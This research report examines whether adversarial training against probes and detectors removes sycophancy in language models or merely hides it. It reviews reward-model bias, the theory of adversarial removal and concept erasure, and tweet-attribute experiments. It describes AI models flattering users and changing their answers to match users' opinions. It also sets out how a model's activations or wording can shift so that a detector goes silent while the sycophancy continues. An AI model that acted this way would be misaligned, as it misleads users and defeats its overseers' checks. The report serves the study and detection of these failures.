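# Can adversarial training remove sycophancy, or only make it harder to detect?

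## What sycophancy is and what it means to remove it

A language model is sycophantic when the user's stated views or wishes change an answer that should not depend on them. This is a well-known problem in chat assistants, and in April 2025 it led OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). One way to reduce sycophancy is to train a second system, a detector, to recognise sycophantic answers, and then train the assistant to avoid triggering it. The assistant may then stop changing its answers to suit the user, or it may keep doing so in ways the detector misses, and the detector's readings alone cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

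For example, suppose a user pastes in a sonnet and asks for comments, and the assistant calls the imagery fresh and the final couplet weak. When a second user pastes in the same sonnet and adds "I really like the poem", the assistant calls the couplet moving. When a third writes "I really dislike the poem", it calls the imagery tired. The sonnet is the same each time, so the assistant's verdict changes because of the users' opinions.

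Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, measure this by asking a model to comment on many poems, three times each: once neutrally, once with the remark "I really like the poem", and once with "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judges which comments are more positive, and the paper reports how often each remark produces a more positive response than the neutral request does. If the user's opinion has no effect, the two rates are about equal. In a completely sycophantic model, the rate is 100% for "like" and 0% for "dislike". The method doesn't require judging the poem itself, because it only compares the model's responses with each other.

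The procedure comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants and distinguished four kinds of sycophancy. The poem is an example of feedback sycophancy, where the assistant's praise or criticism depends on whether the user likes the work. In "Are you sure?" sycophancy, the assistant backs down when the user questions a correct answer; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. In answer sycophancy, the assistant shifts its answer towards a belief the user mentions. Even a wrong guess hedged with "but I'm really not sure" cut LLaMA 2's accuracy by up to 27%. In mimicry sycophancy, the assistant repeats the user's error. For example, when the user attributes John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, the assistant analyses it as Plath's, though it correctly names Donne when asked directly who wrote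 it.

Researchers have since applied the word to a much wider range of behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most counted open flattery, but they were less consistent about softened criticism and a reassuring tone. Model rankings can also reverse depending on the test. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark built on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social validation in responses to requests for advice.

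In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreeing with a user's claim and praising the user correspond to separate patterns inside a model, and that they could strengthen or weaken either one without affecting the other. A detector trained on examples of false agreement may therefore miss flattery, and training a model against that detector may not reduce its flattery.

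### Why human feedback can reward sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text and is then trained further to be useful. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. People cannot rate millions of responses, so developers train a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons between pairs of responses and then scores responses itself. Training a language model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language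 model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

If people comparing responses favour those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score such responses higher. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They described each pair of responses with 23 features and found that a match with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response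 still scored higher 45% of the time.

A modest tilt in the reward is enough to shift behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of the shift for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the probability that the original model endorses it. Let A be the average reward for responses that endorse the belief, C the average reward for responses that do not, and β the strength of optimisation, which is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. For weak optimisation, the probability of endorsement changes by approximately

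β × p(1 − p) × (A − C).

If the original model endorses the belief 20% of the time, and both β and the gap in average reward are 0.5, the rate rises by 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) × 0.5, or 0.04, to about 24%. The rate would fall instead if endorsing responses had the lower average reward. The middle factor approaches zero as the model becomes certain of its answer, so confident knowledge gives some protection. Average rewards predict the direction less reliably under strong optimisation, because a few endorsing responses with very high rewards can reverse it.

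The size of the tilt toward agreement in real data is less settled. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often right, so they graded the validity of users' claims before counting anything as sycophantic. In the three datasets of human comparisons they examined, the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Much of that preference occurred where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about morals and personal relations, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it.

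Human feedback probably teaches some sycophancy, and how much depends on who makes the comparisons and what they compare. It is unlikely to be the only source, because Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Further optimisation against its reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Better preference data might help but not be enough, which is a reason to look for ways to penalise sycophancy directly.

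### Probes and detectors as training signals

When a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from them. To build one for sycophancy, a researcher collects responses labeled as sycophantic or not, records the activations h for each one, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for sycophantic responses and low for the rest.

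In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe can pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest. For sycophancy, the obvious example is agreement. If every sycophantic example agrees with the user and every other example disagrees, the probe may succeed by recognising agreement, and a model trained against it may learn to contradict people who are right.

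"Detector" is a broader term for any learned system that scores a model for a behaviour, including probes and language models that inspect another model's written reasoning or output. A detector flags a case when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by whoever runs it. Its true positive rate is the share of real cases it catches. Lowering the threshold raises that rate but also produces more false alarms.

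Researchers can turn a sycophancy detector into a training signal by subtracting its score from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman replace the reward R with R − λS, where S is a probe's sycophancy score and λ sets how heavily it counts. In standard probing, according to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers train the model once and afterwards use it only to generate activations. But when the score feeds back into reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing, and any change that lowers S earns reward, even if the model remains just as sycophantic.

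This is one of two procedures that researchers call adversarial training. In the other, people or programs write prompts designed to provoke failure, such as ones in which a user insists on a false date or pleads for praise of a bad business plan, and the model trains on good responses to them. That method needs no detector, but the model may learn to resist only the kinds of pressure that the designers thought of.

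This report considers adversarial training against a learned detector. The detector may stay fixed while the model changes, or it may train alongside the model as an adversary, relearning its task as the model learns to defeat it. In both cases, the reward depends on what the detector detects, so training can exploit any gap between that and the model's behaviour.

### Three meanings of removal

Saying that training has "removed" something from a model can mean that the information is absent, that it is present but has no effect on the answer, or that the behaviour no longer appears.

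Absence is the most demanding standard. It suits some problems. For example, a system that screens job applications doesn't need the applicant's race, and its designers may want no trace of it in the activations. Absence is also hard to establish. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may have low accuracy because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple to find it.

A model can also encode information that it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' activations, but altering those activations no longer affected the model's prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet the same kind of alteration changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies the features that a probe relies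 on. Deleting those that also mattered to the model's output flipped that output far more often than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

To find out whether a model is using a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with that information. Amnesic probing, one of the methods Barez and colleagues describe, removes the component of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, and then checks whether the model behaves differently. A clear change suggests that the model was using the information, provided the subtraction removed nothing else. If behavior doesn't change, the result is less conclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

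The weakest standard is based only on outputs, and research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something, has found that this standard can guarantee little. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, treat removing the influence of data from a model and keeping content out of its outputs as different goals that call for different methods. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. With most of them, adjusting the classifier's internal activations restored much of the supposedly lost information.

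Removing sycophancy should mean reducing the effect of the user's opinion on the answer. The assistant still has to represent that opinion, because it cannot correct a mistaken belief without taking in what the belief is. If a user says Plath wrote "Song", for example, the assistant has to register that claim to correct it to Donne. So if a probe can still read the user's opinion from the activations after training, that is not evidence that the training failed.

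Even that effect should not vanish everywhere, because users sometimes have good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior, revising answers in light of new information. In their tests, a false claim moved models more when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it came from the user. Whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer also made little difference, which is hard to explain by a pure wish to please. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 was also much less likely to accept the same suggestions from a credible source, at 27% against 98%, and half of those suggestions were correct. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to accept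 suggestions from either source. A model can therefore score well on a sycophancy test by becoming stubborn. The poem is an easier case, since "I really like it" is almost no evidence about the couplet.

### Suppression and concealment

Whether a user's opinion sways the answer is one matter, and whether the detector fires is another. Crossing them gives four cases.

| | Detector fires | Detector silent |
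|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy present** | A correct catch, which the penalty discourages | A miss; **concealment**, if training against the detector brought about the silence |
| **Sycophancy absent** | A false alarm, which penalises a sound answer | A correct pass; **suppression**, if training made the behaviour rarer |

Training against a detector pushes answers out of the left-hand column, and it rewards a move to either cell on the right. Suppression means the behaviour becomes rarer, including where nobody used the detector. Concealment means the behaviour continues but the detector used in training no longer flags it. (The unlearning literature often uses "suppression" for hiding something that is still there, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.) Neither term implies that the model has a plan. Concealment requires only a training procedure that rewards whatever lowers the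 detector's score.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, describe the same two possible outcomes for deception. They observe that a detector does not remove the incentive to lie when raters prefer the lie. The response with the highest reward is still a lie that the detector misses. The same is true of sycophancy when the reward model favors agreement, because the response that maximizes R − λS flatters the user and keeps S low.

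The detector's readings alone cannot show whether training removed sycophancy or concealed it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 answers are sycophantic and the detector has a true positive rate of 90%, so it flags 36 of them, ignoring false alarms. After training it flags 2. If its true positive rate is still 90%, only about 2 sycophantic answers remain. If the rate has dropped to 5%, all 40 remain. Training could also have removed some sycophancy and concealed the rest, since 10 sycophantic answers and a rate of 20% would also produce 2 flags. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of the behaviour that played no part in the training, such as asking about the same poem three times.

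## Theory: what fooling one detector does and does not guarantee

Much of the theory of training against a detector comes from work on hiding protected attributes, which are facts about a person, such as race or gender, that should not affect a model's decision. That problem is simpler than sycophancy in one respect. Training cannot change a person's gender, so it can succeed only by making the gender unreadable, and that condition can be defined precisely in mathematical terms.

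### The two-player objective

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the usual training procedure to make a classifier trained on labelled synthetic images work on unlabelled photographs. The procedure trains the classifier's internal features to look the same for both kinds of image. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) applied it to tweets, training the features to hide the writer's race, gender or age instead of an image's origin.

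Three networks take part. An encoder turns an input into a representation h, which is a list of numbers. A task classifier uses h to predict the label the developers care about, such as whether a tweet is happy or sad. The adversary uses the same h to predict the protected attribute Z. Let L_y be the task classifier's loss and L_z the adversary's, where a higher loss means worse predictions. The objective is

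E = L_y − λ L_z.

Training adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to minimize E, and the adversary to maximize it. Because L_z has a minus sign in E, the adversary raises E by lowering its own loss. The two sides balance at a saddle point, where neither can do better by changing only its own weights.

Each training step runs as follows, where θ_h, θ_y and θ_z are the weights of the encoder, task classifier and adversary, and μ is the step size.

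1. The encoder computes h and passes it to the other two networks, which make their predictions.
2. The adversary improves: θ_z ← θ_z − μ ∂L_z/∂θ_z.
3. The task classifier improves: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y.
4. The encoder moves to help the task classifier and hurt the adversary: θ_h ← θ_h − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_h − λ ∂L_z/∂θ_h).

The weight λ determines what happens when those two aims conflict. If an encoder weight has ∂L_y/∂θ_h = −0.2 and ∂L_z/∂θ_h = −0.5, increasing it helps both the task classifier and the adversary. With λ = 0.1, the bracket in step 4 equals −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, and the weight goes up. With λ = 1, it equals −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the weight goes down even though this hurts the task classifier. At λ = 0, the adversary has no influence on the encoder. As λ grows towards infinity, the encoder's objective reduces to hiding the attribute, as *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial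 Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) points out. Very large values are impractical, and Elazar and Goldberg found training extremely unstable above 5.

Step 4 is awkward for standard training software, which updates every network to lower the same total loss. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer, which has no weights of its own, passes h forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary receives ordinary gradients and improves, while the encoder receives reversed ones and changes h in ways that make the adversary do worse. A later version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), instead multiplies the gradient by −1 and the adversary's loss by λ, so λ also scales the adversary's own steps.

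### What the adversary's loss measures

Suppose training ends with the adversary guessing at random. To see how little follows from that, it helps to measure information in bits. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at h, and for an attribute split evenly between two values it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of h. The difference between them is the mutual information,

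I(h;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

and it equals zero only when h and Z are independent, in which case no classifier of any kind can do better than guessing.

Nobody can observe H(Z|h) directly, but the adversary's loss is observable. For each example the adversary gives a probability q(z|h) to every value of Z, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q for the true value. Write p(z|h) for the correct probabilities. Then

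−log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q).

Averaged over the data, the term −log₂ p becomes H(Z|h). The term log₂(p/q) becomes an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the adversary's probabilities are from the correct ones. Call that average D. It is never negative, so the adversary's loss is never below H(Z|h), and substituting into the definition of mutual information gives

H(Z) − L_z = I(h;Z) − D.

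The left-hand side, the information the adversary appears to find, equals the information actually present minus what the adversary misses, so it is only a lower bound on I(h;Z). *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) and *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both use this result to explain why adversarial training leaves information about Z in h.

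An adversary that predicts Z better than chance shows that h contains information about Z. Suppose Z is evenly split, and the adversary always gives 80% probability to the value it predicts and is right 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.72 bits, so h must contain at least 0.28 bits about Z. An adversary at chance gives each value 50% every time, so its loss is 1 bit and the bound is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so that bound holds for every representation, including one that stores Z outright. In that case, I(h;Z) and D are both 1 bit and cancel, which leaves the loss at 1 bit.

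The encoder can reduce the left-hand side either by removing information about Z or by raising D, which it does by putting that information into a form the adversary reads badly. The objective rewards both equally.

Only the best possible adversary rules out the second route. If q equals p for every h, then D is zero, and a loss of H(Z) proves that Z is independent of h. Ganin and Lempitsky state that the classifier's loss measures how different two sets of features are, provided that the classifier has been trained optimally. They also note that the features keep changing during training. The guarantee in *Trade-offs and Guarantees* likewise concerns the optimal adversary, and it assumes that the adversary has no outside information about the attribute. An attacker who also knows where a tweet came from could infer the attribute more accurately than the theorem allows.

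To guarantee removal, training would have to lower an upper bound on I(h;Z), the information h holds about Z. Gupta and colleagues construct such a bound by rewriting I(h;Z) as the information h holds about the whole input, minus the information it holds about the input once Z is known. They then use an upper bound for the first term and a lower bound for the second. They also prove that limiting I(h;Z) limits how far any algorithm that makes decisions based on h can favour one group over another. This is a much stronger guarantee than an adversary's failure provides, but it relies on restricting how much h retains about the input in general.

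### How the bound fails in practice

A real adversary falls short of the optimum partly because it is small and can compute only some functions of h. Information that those functions can't extract raises D without lowering I(h;Z). Gupta and colleagues saw this on UCI Adult, a standard fairness dataset, with representations from an adversarial method called LAFTR. On a few of those representations, logistic regression and support vector machines, both comparatively simple classifiers, gave similar outcomes to both groups, but multilayer networks and random forests made unfair predictions.

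A larger adversary doesn't solve the problem, because training may not find the right weights even when the network has enough capacity. Gupta and colleagues also examined two adversarial methods whose developers had reported near-perfect removal on UCI Adult. They trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the protected attribute. It failed completely on the raw representations, but succeeded after they rescaled each number in the representation to have mean zero and standard deviation one. A network's first layer can absorb this rescaling into its weights, so the original architecture was already capable of predicting the attribute, but training had not found the solution. Building a similar normalisation into the adversary made little difference.

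The adversary also has to keep up with a changing encoder. Suppose the representation is a single number, positive when Z = 1 and negative when Z = 0. Once the adversary learns this rule, the encoder flips the sign, and the adversary is wrong every time, with a loss well above 1 bit. By the time the adversary has learned the opposite rule, the encoder has flipped back. The adversary's accuracy could average about 50% over the whole run, even though the number reveals Z perfectly at every moment. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests giving adversaries extra training for this reason, to bring them closer to the best predictor.

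The simplest check is to stop training the encoder and then train an attacker, a fresh classifier that gets as long as it needs on a fixed target. Chen and colleagues did this for six adversarial methods meant to hide people's gender and identity in motion-sensor data while keeping their activity readable. They scored recovery on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (accuracy on unprotected data). For gender, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18, while the attackers scored between 56 and 66. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same pattern in text, where attackers beat chance after the adversary no longer could. Even when an attacker fails, its result is only a lower bound on how much information can be recovered.

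Finite data adds a further gap, because the identity above concerns population averages and experimenters see only samples. On 10,000 test examples, the accuracy of guessing varies by about half a percentage point between samples, so an attribute that can be predicted with 50.5% accuracy can easily look like one that does not leak. An adversary with little training data may also memorise its examples and do badly on new ones, even though an adversary with more data would succeed.

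Sometimes an attribute cannot be removed completely without hurting performance on the task. Suppose that half the CVs in a dataset are labelled "managerial", that men wrote 80% of those, and that women wrote 80% of the rest. The label then carries 0.28 bits of information about gender, and any representation from which a classifier can recover the label exactly must contain at least that much. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict between keeping task information and removing the attribute, and propose preserving only the task information that the attribute does not already supply. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) proves that the conflict forces a minimum error on any fair classifier, even when a perfect classifier exists, and that the conflict disappears when the task and the attribute are independent. Removing sycophancy presents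 the same difficulty, because agreeing with users and answering correctly tend to go together.

### Linear concept erasure

Researchers can calculate the best possible performance for some restricted kinds of adversary. Linear classifiers are the most studied of these. Like a standard probe, they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Concept erasure means editing representations so that a given class of classifiers cannot detect a concept in them. It is usually applied to a finished model's representations, so the encoder stays fixed during editing.

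Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the component of h along that classifier's direction, and repeats on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common value. *Null It Out* applied 35 rounds of this to GloVe word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, got only chance accuracy on the same embeddings, so someone who tried only that one might have concluded that the gender information was gone.

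INLP can also delete more than it has to. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) returned to the two-player game but restricted one player to linear predictors and the other to deleting a fixed number of directions from h. They solved the game exactly when the predictor is a linear regression. Deleting the single direction along which h and the attribute vary together leaves the regression nothing to use, whereas INLP would usually begin with a different direction and need more rounds. They found no exact solution for classification, so their method, R-LACE, replaces the set of allowed deletions with a smoother set that contains it, then searches the larger set by alternating gradient steps. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting one well-chosen direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well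 as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the embedding less.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution for classification. It shows that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, if and only if the average h is the same for every value of Z. (Cross-entropy is convex, which roughly means that the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of their average.) Equal averages are sufficient because replacing all the predictions within a class by their average cannot increase the loss. Since the classifier is linear, this average is its prediction at the class's mean h. If the means are equal, that prediction is the same for every class, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the classifier.

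The LEACE formula makes the means coincide while changing h as little as possible, measured by average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h]).

Here E[h] is the average representation. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with Z, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. For an attribute with two values, this deletes one direction. For part of speech, which had 18 values, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the representations of the language model BERT. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing.

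LEACE's guarantee is exact on the data used to fit the formula, but it does not automatically extend to new data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. LEACE forces a linear probe to score at chance on the fitting data, so that score provides no further evidence. Erasure also does not ensure that later decisions ignore the attribute. In a test with short biographies, LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations.

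### Four points that defeat every logistic regression

A small example shows how much a linear guarantee can miss. Let h consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Let Z = 1 when the signs match and Z = 0 when they differ.

| x₁ | x₂ | Z | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

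The average of the two points with Z = 1 is (0, 0), and so is the average of the two points with Z = 0. By the LEACE condition, no logistic regression can achieve a lower cross-entropy than predicting 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit. For instance, a regression that scores each point by x₁ + x₂ has a loss of only 0.18 bits on (1, 1), but 3.07 bits on (−1, −1), where it assigns high probability to the wrong label, and 1 bit on each of the others, for an average of 1.31 bits. LEACE would not change these points, because there is no correlation to remove. Yet the product of the two coordinates determines Z exactly, so h contains the full 1 bit of information about Z. A network needs only two hidden units to compute Z. One outputs x₁ + x₂ and the other −x₁ − x₂, each replaced by 0 when negative. Their sum is 2 when the signs of the coordinates match and 0 when they differ.

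The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. The rule "predict Z = 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and Z = 0 otherwise" is right on three of the four points. The INLP paper defines protection by accuracy, so under its definition these points are unprotected even against linear classifiers. Both definitions are reasonable, but a claim that a representation is "linearly guarded" means little without knowing which one it uses. He and colleagues make a related point that groups with equal means can still differ in how often a linear score ranks one group's members above the other's.

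Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a similar example to show that later layers of a model can recover what erasure was supposed to remove. A log-linear model turns linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does, and log-linear guardedness means that no such model can predict Z from h appreciably better than by ignoring h. They then add a four-class log-linear classifier that can predict almost perfectly which quadrant a point lies in, and the quadrant determines Z. Processing cannot increase the total information about Z, but here it increases the information that a limited classifier can use. They prove that a two-class output cannot leak Z in this way if the representation is guarded against linear rules with a cut-off, a stricter requirement that the four points do not meet. A language model chooses each word from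 a vocabulary of many thousands, so the two-class result offers it little protection.

Linear protection can also fail within subgroups. Suppose the task is to predict x₁. Among the points where x₁ = 1, Z is 1 exactly when x₂ is positive, so a linear classifier restricted to those points predicts Z without error. He et al. found this kind of leak in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attack on the whole dataset did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, but attackers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They also prove that when the task and attribute are associated, any edit that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the attribute both across the whole population and within each task label also removes all linear signal for the task. Similarly,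 a sycophancy probe might detect nothing across all prompts but still work well on medical questions alone.

*LEACE* conjectures that, in general, no tractable edit can hide a protected attribute Z from every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold Z in encrypted form, so that no feasible attacker would find it even though the mutual information between Z and the representation was high. The paper also leaves open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode protected attributes nonlinearly.

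### When the target is a behaviour

Unlike a protected attribute, sycophancy is something training can change. If a model stops being sycophantic, the detector has no sycophancy left to detect, so the outlook for adversarial training is better than the results on protected attributes alone would suggest.

Much depends on what the detector sends back. Suppose the reward is R − λS, as in Papadatos and Freedman's proposal, where S is the detector's score, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. If R depends only on the text, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's weights is

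E[(R − λS) ∇log π(y|x)] − λ E[∇S].

The ∇log π term uses only the score's value, and it makes high-reward responses more likely. The ∇S term exists only when the detector reads the model's activations, and training uses it only if gradients can flow back through the detector, as they do through a gradient reversal layer. For a linear probe with score w·h + b, this term pushes the activations in the direction −w, whatever the response says. If later layers don't use that direction, or adjust to the shift, the probe's score falls and the assistant praises the sonnet exactly as before. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the output probabilities haven't changed.

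When the detector returns only a score, training puts less direct pressure on the activations. The weights are fixed between updates, so the same prompt and response produce the same activations, and the score can only favour some responses over others. The activations still drift as the weights change over many updates, but no term in the update specifically pushes them away from what the probe detects.

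Selecting among responses can produce concealment even without training. Suppose that 40% of a model's responses are sycophantic and the detector catches 90% of them, with no false alarms. Sycophantic responses earn a reward of 1, sound ones earn 0.5, and a flag subtracts 1. The sycophantic responses that the detector misses then score highest, although they make up only 4% of the model's output. Best-of-N sampling picks one of these whenever it draws at least one, which happens 48% of the time with 16 draws and 93% with 64. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would make such responses more common. The same reasoning applies when the reward includes a lie detector.

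The penalty can change the model in three ways. Its activations can change while its text stays the same, which defeats a probe. Its wording can change while its verdict still follows the user's opinion, which defeats a detector that reads text. For example, "This is a moving couplet" might become "Many readers will find the couplet moving". Or its conduct can change so that the verdict no longer depends on whether the user likes the poem, and only this change is suppression. Which change occurs depends on the detector's blind spots, how much reward the model loses by being candid, and which responses it produces during training, since reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a response that never occurs.

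Testing the result with a newly trained attacker is also harder for sycophancy than for protected attributes. Training doesn't change the gender of a tweet's author, so the old labels still apply. Sycophancy labels describe particular responses, and the trained model writes different ones, so someone has to collect and label new responses before training an attacker.

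## Experiments on removing race, gender and age from text representations

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers, called attackers, to test whether adversarial training could hide a tweet writer's race, gender or age. Most later experiments on text either build on their work or dispute its findings.

### The tweet experiments

The experiments used two collections of tweets. In one, a statistical model assigned race labels based on the author's location and the words of the tweet, and the experiments used only tweets labelled with more than 80% confidence. These labels follow dialect closely, so race is unusually easy to predict from the text. The other collection has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators judged each user's gender from a name and photograph, and age from a birth date or the year the user started a degree.

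Each classifier had one of two tasks, neither of which requires knowing anything about the author. In the sentiment task, it had to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The researchers labelled these tweets by their emojis, then deleted the emojis from the text. In the mention task, it had to tell whether a tweet mentioned another user, after the researchers had deleted the usernames. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, and was balanced so that a random guess at the attribute would be right half the time.

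The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads words in order and summarises the tweet as 300 numbers. The task classifier and the adversary each had a single hidden layer and took those numbers as input, with a gradient reversal layer between the adversary and the encoder. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same training tweets. For comparison, they also trained attackers on encoders trained without an adversary.

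| Task | Attribute | Attacker accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker accuracy after adversarial training | Gap between attacker and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

The adversary's own accuracy stayed near 50% in all four cases, which on its own would suggest that the attribute had been removed. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0%. The table gives the gap as 5 points instead of 7 because it compares their distances from chance, which are 1 point and 6 points. Accuracy of 49% on a two-way question is as informative as 51%, since reversing all the answers would turn one into the other.

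Adversarial training did remove some information. Leakage of race in the sentiment task fell from 14.5 points above chance to 6.0, and task accuracy fell by 2.7 points. For gender, leakage fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5. The adversary's score was close to chance in both cases, so this difference could not be detected from it.

Leakage was worse when one racial group wrote most of the happy tweets in the training data and the other wrote most of the sad ones. Encoding race then helped an encoder with no adversary predict sentiment, and attackers recovered race with 73.5% accuracy. Adversarial training reduced this to 60.6%. The researchers trained and tested the attackers on balanced data to make sure they weren't just inferring race from sentiment.

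### Why the adversary missed the information

Overfitting doesn't fully explain why attackers could still recover the attributes. If the encoder and adversary had completely removed an attribute from the training tweets, and it reappeared only in new ones, then attackers trained on 90% of the training tweets and tested on the other 10% would have scored about 50%. When Elazar and Goldberg ran this test, the attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the adversary had missed information in the tweets it trained on. On a further 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker for race in the sentiment task reached 59.7%, so the 56.0% in the table is probably an underestimate.

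They also tried to strengthen the adversary. Raising its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 reduced leakage of gender and age, but not of race in the sentiment task. Changing the adversary's weight λ gave similarly mixed results. Using several adversaries with different starting weights was more promising, but not reliable. Race leakage was 57.4% with two adversaries, which was worse than with one, and fell to 54.8% with five. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task at all. On the skewed data, every larger adversary they tried left more leakage than the standard one.

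To find where the remaining information was, they swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a well-protected one. An encoder has word embeddings, which represent single words, and a recurrent part that combines them. An attacker recovered race 67.8% of the time with the leaky recurrent part and the protected embeddings, and 59.3% of the time with the protected recurrent part and the leaky embeddings. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words.

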